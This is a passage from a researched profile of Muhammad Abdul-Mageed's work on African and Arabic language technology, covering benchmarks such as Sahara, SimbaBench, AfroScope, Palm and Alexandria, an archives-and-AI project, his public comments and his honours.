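SERENGETI labels text but does not generate it, so the group built Cheetah, a text generation model that also covers 517 African languages. The group also built Toucan, which translates between 150 pairs of African languages. The papers on both models appeared in 2024, according to IIT Gandhinagar's index of research in the field.

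### Testing commercial models on text

By 2025 many people were using general chatbots for tasks that had once needed specialised models. In *Where Are We?*, Adebara, Toyin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 general language models on a new benchmark, Sahara, which combines 30 public datasets into 16 tasks. They sampled 600 items for each task and gave the models a few worked examples in the prompt.

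Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 38.85, followed by GPT-4o with 36.94. The best open model scored 35.57. These totals mix accuracy with measures of translation and summary quality, so they are not percentages of correct answers, and the results for single tasks are more informative:

| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | accuracy | 78.54 | 85.19 |
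| Sentiment | accuracy | 56.33 | 56.45 |
| Mathematical word problems | exact answers | 16.98 | 22.34 |
| Identifying the language | accuracy | 20.56 | 13.34 |
| Translation | BLEU | 9.99 | 18.34 |

Claude translated much better into English, with an average BLEU score of about 19, than from English or French into African languages, where it averaged 9 to 11. Both models are now well out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to what a current chatbot can do.

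The team tested no specialised African models, so Sahara does not show whether they are better than the chatbots. The closest comparison is on language identification, because Sahara took its sentences from AfroLID's data, on which SERENGETI had scored above 97. That comparison is unfair to the chatbots, because SERENGETI had trained on thousands of labelled sentences in each language, while they saw only a handful of examples in all.

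Adebara and colleagues also returned to language policy. Only 45 of Sahara's 517 languages had more than one dataset, and most of the 45 have official status or a very large share of their country's speakers. They conclude that policy determines how much data a language has, and therefore how well models handle it. The pattern is consistent with that conclusion, but it would also appear if governments and dataset builders both favoured widely spoken languages.

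### Speech

The group's work on speech gives better evidence on that point. Elmadany, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gathered 8,605 hours of recordings from 26 public sources for *Voice of a Continent*. They found public recordings for only 61 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages and dialects, and less than an hour for most of these. The amount recorded in a language had little to do with its number of speakers. Nigerian Pidgin, with roughly 120 million speakers, had 0.21 hours, while South Ndebele, with 2.4 million, had 223. South Ndebele is one of South Africa's official languages, and a single project had recorded all eleven the country had at the time. Official status seems to greatly affect how much speech is available, even for a small language.

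The team turned the recordings into a benchmark, SimbaBench, and used it to test open speech-to-text models. They then fine-tuned these models on 215 hours of African speech, five hours for each of 43 languages, and called the results Simba. The table gives the average word error rate before and after fine-tuning for three of the five models.

| Original model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMS (Meta) | 75.90% | 48.11% |
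| SeamlessM4T (Meta) | 146.69% | 41.65% |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | 611.91% | 60.56% |

An error rate can exceed 100% because words the system wrongly adds count as errors. Whisper officially covered only nine African languages and often produced long stretches of unrelated text in the others. MMS, which covered the most African languages, did best before fine-tuning.

Part of the improvement comes from testing Simba on the same collections that supplied its training data. Even so, the gains are large for only five hours of data per language. All the Simba models began as multilingual models built by others, so the results support adapting broad models rather than replacing them. But error rates stayed above 100% for some languages, including Susu and Tigrinya.

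Elmadany and colleagues thank CLEAR Global, a nonprofit that helps people get information in their own languages, "for funding from the Gates Foundation". *Where Are We?* also thanks CLEAR Global but doesn't mention the foundation. Neither paper gives an amount or explains what the money paid for.

A newer comparison favours broad models more clearly. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research Africa tested 52 open speech models on 39 African languages for *PazaBench*. The nine best were all versions of Omnilingual ASR, Meta's system for more than 1,600 languages. The top version had a median word error rate of 34%, against 52% for the best version of MMS and 98% for Whisper large-v3. Adebara co-authored Omnilingual ASR, so part of the work of including African languages had moved into the general models.

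Muchai and colleagues did not test Simba, and the 34% comes from a different set of recordings than Simba's 41.65%, so these two papers don't show which is better. They also warn that some models may have been trained on the test recordings. Real use is probably harder than these tests. In *AfriVox-v2*, Awobade, Ashungafac and Olatunji (2026) tested Omnilingual ASR, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and other systems on unscripted African speech, and report that current models still generalise poorly to noisy recordings and specialised subjects.

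### AfroScope

The group returned to language identification with *AfroScope* (Kwon, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2026), which covers 640 African languages. They used average F1 to compare their new models with the original AfroLID and with GlotLID, a general tool for languages with little data. The best of the new models is SERENGETI with new training data and a second step, called Mirror, that rechecks uncertain answers when the language is easily confused with others.

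| Test | African languages | AfroLID | GlotLID | AfroScope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES+ | 54 | 61.96 | 95.25 | 97.44 |
| Human rights texts | 117 | 56.61 | 74.01 | 77.91 |
| Web text | 25 | 90.51 | 94.33 | 96.72 |
| SmolSent translations | 53 | 58.06 | 80.21 | 85.70 |
| News | 21 | 79.77 | 90.87 | 90.13 |
| Stories | 141 | 52.53 | 76.95 | 76.03 |
| AfroScope's own test | 640 | 69.04 | 71.85 | 97.87 |

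AfroLID scored lower than the general tool on every test, often by more than 20 points. Its 2022 score of 95.95 evidently depended on test sentences that resembled its training data. Kwon and colleagues found that 94.7% of the training data was religious text, mostly Bible translations, although the original paper had described it as covering many kinds of writing.

Most of the improvement came from better data. When the team trained SERENGETI on AfroLID's data plus a smaller African collection, it scored 52.35 on FLORES+. With GlotLID's data it scored 95.80. AfroScope draws on all three sources, so its success depends heavily on text that GlotLID, a general project, had collected. The benefit of Mirror is harder to judge because the published scores from before that step appear to contain a copying error. The retrained AfroLID and SERENGETI have identical scores on four of the seven tests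 and are within 0.02 points of each other on the rest, which is very unlikely for two different networks.

On its own test, AfroScope beat GlotLID by 26 points, but GlotLID's training data covers only 523 of the 640 languages, so GlotLID could not have scored much above 82. AfroScope's leads of two to five points on the first four tests are a fairer measure. GlotLID scored slightly higher on news and stories, where Kwon and colleagues found that some test sentences overlapped with GlotLID's training data.

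They also tried three commercial models on a smaller version of the 640-language test, with 100 sentences per language. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.40, GPT-5.4-mini 45.30 and Gemini Pro 36.40, while the retrained SERENGETI scored 97.71. SERENGETI had the advantage of training on text from the same sources, and GPT-5.4-mini is a small model. But GlotLID scored 69.08 even though it lacks labels for some of the languages, so a small dedicated tool was still the better choice for sorting African text by language in 2026.

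## Archives, Abu Dhabi, honours and public views, 2021 to 2026

In 2021 Abdul-Mageed took on a project outside his usual subjects, on how archives can use AI and still keep trustworthy records. He directs it with Luciana Duranti, an archival scholar at UBC.

### InterPARES Trust AI

The project is the fifth phase of InterPARES, a long-running research programme on digital records. Each phase has studied a different technology, and InterPARES gives the dates of the AI phase as 2021 to 2026. Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council is funding it with $2.5 million over five years, according to UBC iSchool. The project, usually called I Trust AI, has four aims:

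1. Find AI technologies that could help with the most serious problems in archives.
2. Work out the benefits and risks of using AI on records.
3. Make sure that archival principles inform how people develop responsible AI.
4. Check the results through case studies and demonstrations.

People use public records as evidence, for example to prove that they hold a right. In *I Trust AI*, a set of slides about the project, Duranti and Abdul-Mageed list several reasons to be careful when using AI with these records. Its answers are only probable, people often can't inspect how it reached them, and it is hard to say who is responsible for a mistake. They add that AI relies on past decisions, while in human affairs "tomorrow rarely resembles today".

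Duranti and Abdul-Mageed mainly object that earlier researchers using AI in archives usually took an existing tool and tried it on a single collection. For instance, one project used handwriting recognition to make old letters searchable. They argue that off-the-shelf tools limit which problems archives can tackle, and that many carry biases from carelessly collected data. They want archival theory to shape the tools instead. Duranti evidently wrote the slides, since they describe the project as directed by "myself and Muhammad Abdul-Mageed", so the argument may be mostly hers. But it is close to the one Abdul-Mageed and Adebara made about African languages.

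They expected to build tools to translate, process printed and handwritten text, describe images, summarise and classify, and another to rewrite text to remove bias, hate and sexism. Such rewriting is hard to reconcile with an archive's duty to keep records as they were, unless readers can always see the original. General AI models can now do several of these tasks, which weakens the case for building separate tools, though it doesn't settle who is responsible for errors.

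These were plans, and Duranti and Abdul-Mageed don't say which tools his group would build, so his technical contribution is unclear. The network's growth is clearer. The slides list 88 partner organisations and 78 professional collaborators. In *Afro-Arabic AI*, a talk in Alexandria, Egypt, Abdul-Mageed (2024) gave figures of 98 partners and 128 collaborators for what is almost certainly the same project, along with about 60 graduate assistants a year.

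### Posts at UBC and MBZUAI

UBC promoted Abdul-Mageed to associate professor in the second half of 2022 or soon after. UBC iSchool called him an assistant professor when it reported the TURJUMAN award of June 2022, but an associate professor when it reported his press comments on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November. He also launched Learnera.ai, a free site that teaches deep learning to people with little or no background in it.

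Abdul-Mageed was a visiting associate professor at MBZUAI before he became an adjunct there. He held the visiting title by December 2023, according to MBZUAI's *Polyglot programs* (2023). His MBZUAI staff profile has no dates for either post, but it includes citation counts from mid-February 2023, so he may have joined early that year.

His UBC profile gives no reason or start date for his current leave, which lasts until January 2027.

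### Palm: from dialect to culture

*Palm* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for testing language models' knowledge of the cultures of all 22 Arab countries. A model can write good Arabic and still have little of this knowledge. The paper mentions an Arabic model, trained on text translated from English, that suggested having a beer after prayer. Twelve of the 44 authors listed MBZUAI as an affiliation and four listed UBC. Abdul-Mageed listed both, along with an organisation called Invertible AI.

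The authors, all native speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, spent about a year writing 17,411 pairs of requests and good answers. The pairs cover 20 topics, such as food, proverbs, local celebrations and national history. About a quarter are in one of ten dialects, and the rest are in Modern Standard Arabic. The guidelines were 100 pages long, and at least two other team members reviewed each pair.

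Coverage of the 22 countries is uneven. The team had local members for only 15 of them. People from neighbouring countries wrote the material for Bahrain, Comoros, Djibouti, Iraq, Libya, Qatar and Somalia, and Alwajih and colleagues acknowledge that it may lack depth. Eleven countries and a general category account for 92% of the pairs, and the other eleven countries account for the remaining 1,345.

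The team gave 1,926 of the requests to 18 language models and evaluated the answers in three ways:

- Automatic checks measured whether a model repeated itself, answered in Arabic, and answered a dialect request in the same dialect.
- Three language models (GPT-4o, Command R+ and Qwen 2.5 72B) compared each answer with the human one and rated its correctness from 1 to 10.
- At least three people rated each answer in a smaller sample from five models.

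The models failed most consistently on dialect. When someone wrote to them in dialect, they replied in standard Arabic about nine times out of ten. Two versions of Llama 3.1 did best, replying in dialect 10.56% of the time, compared with 9.44% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 8.33% for GPT-4o. The published percentages all fit a test of 180 requests, in which case only four answers separate Llama from GPT-4o. Some users may have been happy with a standard answer, since educated Arabic speakers are used to reading standard Arabic, but those who wanted a reply in dialect rarely got one.

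GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had median correctness scores above 6. The Arabic model Jais-13b and the small version of Llama 3.1 scored between 3 and 4. The models did better on celebrations, history and travel than on sports and food.

These scores need some caution because all three judges were also among the models tested. GPT-4o helped decide the ranking, placed near the top of it, and was not among the five models that people checked. Claude had no such advantage. Across those five models, the human ratings correlated well with the automatic ones, at 0.76, where 1 is a perfect match.

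People seem to have been much harsher than the judges on answers to dialect requests, however. The judges often gave the large models more than 7 for these. The human averages, apparently on the same ten-point scale, were:

| Model | Egypt | Morocco | Syria | Yemen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceGPT-v2-32B | 6.47 | 4.55 | 3.27 | 2.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.15 | 6.23 | 4.65 | 4.28 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 4.71 | 4.44 | 4.03 | 2.58 |
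| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.26 | 2.87 | 3.40 | 1.85 |
| Jais-13b | 4.08 | 3.10 | 2.27 | 2.90 |

No model averaged above 6.5 in any country. With only 20 requests per country, the exact order of the models means little, and Alwajih and colleagues warn that automatic judges can misread dialect and cultural detail.

The comparison between countries is also shaky. The team concluded that models do better on Egypt and the United Arab Emirates than on Iraq, Mauritania or Yemen. Yet Claude scored higher on Yemen (7.0) than on Lebanon (5.8), and GPT-4o scored 7.3 on Djibouti. The dataset has only about 100 pairs for Djibouti, all written by outsiders, so probably a dozen or so were in the test.

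Abdul-Mageed and his colleagues continued this research in several other 2025 papers listed in the ACL Anthology, an index of computational linguistics research. For Jawaher, they collected proverbs from many dialects and found that models could translate them idiomatically but struggled to explain their meaning in context. Pearl tests whether models understand images from Arab cultures. They trained NileChat, a small model, on material about the language, heritage and values of Egyptian and Moroccan communities. It did better than other Arabic models of its size and about as well as some larger ones.

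### Alexandria

*Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) returned to dialect, this time at the level of cities. Its dataset has about 107,000 conversational turns, each in English and in the Arabic of a particular place, from 13 countries and on 11 subjects including health, farming and law. It also records the gender of the speaker and the person addressed, because gender affects the wording in Arabic. El Mekki and Magdy had listed MBZUAI as their affiliation in the Palm paper, but here they and Abdul-Mageed listed UBC.

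Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro generated the conversations in English for each country, and the 55 participants translated them, sometimes with limited help from AI. A second person from the same country checked each translation. Translators rejected about 3% of the sentences. In one Saudi conversation, for example, someone was performing the Umrah pilgrimage in Medina, but it takes place in Mecca.

El Mekki and colleagues tested 24 models and found that they translated much better from dialect into English than the other way round. Native speakers rated the translations that six of the models made into dialect. Average scores for meaning stayed above 3 out of 5, but scores for natural dialect fell to about 2 for some models and countries. Mauritanian Arabic was the hardest.

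Gemini models got the best automatic scores for translating both into English and into dialect. Their into-English scores may be too high, because the correct answers used for scoring are Gemini's own sentences. Gemini 3 Flash's lead in translating into dialect is more convincing, because the native speakers also rated it among the best at writing dialect.

### Public views

Abdul-Mageed's first widely reported comments on chatbots were about how to detect their writing. In MIT Technology Review's *How to spot AI-generated text*, published on 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, he described one of the more successful methods, in which researchers retrain a language model on some texts by people and some by machines until it can tell them apart. He pointed out that this takes powerful computers and access to the model itself, which companies did not allow.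 In the same article, Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face raised a more basic problem, that larger models are harder to detect. Abdul-Mageed also spoke about ChatGPT to Euronews and the French newspaper *Libération*.

A year later he was worried about who benefits from the technology. MBZUAI interviewed him for an article published on 13 December 2023, after a large conference on language processing in Singapore. He said that if developers kept building for English and a few other languages, "we will only widen the already existing gaps". His group had just tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on several kinds of Arabic and concluded that the models were unlikely to be much use to people who move between dialects. But he was "optimistic" about researchers working together across borders, and hoped that computers would improve education and health.

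The evidence since then is mixed. On Palm, the best models came from American companies and easily beat Jais, so Arabic speakers have gained a good deal from development that began with English. The warning fits African languages better, because in his work with Adebara, commercial models were far worse at translating into those languages than out of them.

In the Afro-Arabic AI talk on 14 October 2024, Abdul-Mageed connected culture with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want. One slide was titled "What to Align to?" The next, on cultural bias, showed research by Esin Durmus and colleagues, who had found that language models' answers were closer to public opinion in countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia than elsewhere. The slides are mostly headings and pictures, so they don't include his own answer. The nearest thing to an answer in his published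 work is NileChat, released the following year, whose developers tried to match the values of particular communities.

He made a more general argument in February 2026 at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia. According to the abstract in KAUST's *From Dialects to Peptides*, useful AI for the roughly 1.7 billion people of Africa and the Arabic-speaking world requires researchers to measure what current systems lack, model culture directly (including norms, values and figurative language), and make systems cheap enough to run outside rich institutions.

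Palm covers only part of that second requirement, because its main score measures factual correctness. A model could list every festival in Morocco and still give advice that Moroccans would find rude.

The talk also covered proteins, a new subject for him. Laboratories can identify a peptide, a short chain of amino acids, by breaking it up and weighing the pieces. Abdul-Mageed's group builds models that work out the order of the amino acids from those weights and correct some of their own mistakes. He treats this as another case of decoding a noisy signal, like speech in an unfamiliar dialect.

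### AI safety and policy

UBC News' *UBC experts on the federal government’s AI strategy* (2026), a list for journalists dated 4 June, includes Abdul-Mageed as an expert on "AI safety, risk assessment, and responsible deployment", among other subjects. He has said little in public about the first two. The slides on alignment come closest, but they cover whose values a model reflects, not dangerous capabilities or loss of human control.

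UBC did not include him in a second list, UBC News' *UBC experts on AI safety and regulation* (11 September 2026). It compiled the list after a former Anthropic employee claimed that AI developers believe their models could threaten all human life by 2030. Abdul-Mageed may simply have been unavailable.

He has also advised the Canadian government on generative AI policy, according to the biography KAUST published with his talk. That is the only source for this work, and it doesn't include the date, the department he advised or what his advice was.

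### Honours and career totals

His most prominent recent honour is the 2025 Abdul Hameed Shoman Award for Arab Researchers. The Arab Bank's Abdul Hameed Shoman Foundation in Jordan has given the prize since 1982. For 2025 it chose "Artificial Intelligence and the Arabic Language" as one of two topics in the humanities, social sciences and education. Candidates needed a strong record over the previous five years, and the research had to be done in an Arab country or with the active participation of someone living in one.

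The foundation's award page does not list the 2025 winners. German Jordanian University identifies them as Abdul-Mageed, spelled "Mohammed Abdel Majeed", and Ghassan Mourad of the Lebanese University. In a joint lecture there on AI and Arabic, the two argued that Arabic carries identity and culture as well as information, and that a strong place in AI would help preserve that heritage. Abdul-Mageed's KAUST biography also lists the award. Winners of the same award split a $20,000 prize, so he probably received $10,000. The foundation honoured ten researchers at a ceremony in Amman, according to Times Kuwait's *Kuwaiti researchers win Abdul Hameed Shoman Arab Researchers Award in Amman*.

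Several larger claims rest on the KAUST biography alone:

- more than 10 best paper awards, of which TURJUMAN's is one
- more than 200 peer-reviewed publications
- more than $20 million in research funding
- talks and panels in more than 25 countries

The publication count is plausible, since the ACL Anthology lists 14 papers with his name for 2025 alone, several of them by very large teams. His MBZUAI profile gives more than 3,000 citations as of February 2023 and an h-index of 24, meaning 24 of his papers had at least 24 citations each. It also credits him with three US patents and says he and his group have won more than half a dozen international competitions in translation and language understanding.

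The funding total is harder to interpret. I Trust AI and his two equipment grants come to about $2.9 million, so most of the money must have come from elsewhere. The biography lists the Gates Foundation (through CLEAR Global), Canada's natural sciences council, Google, AMD and Amazon as supporters but gives no amounts. It also doesn't separate money for his own group from shared grants, and I Trust AI alone has more than a hundred co-applicants.
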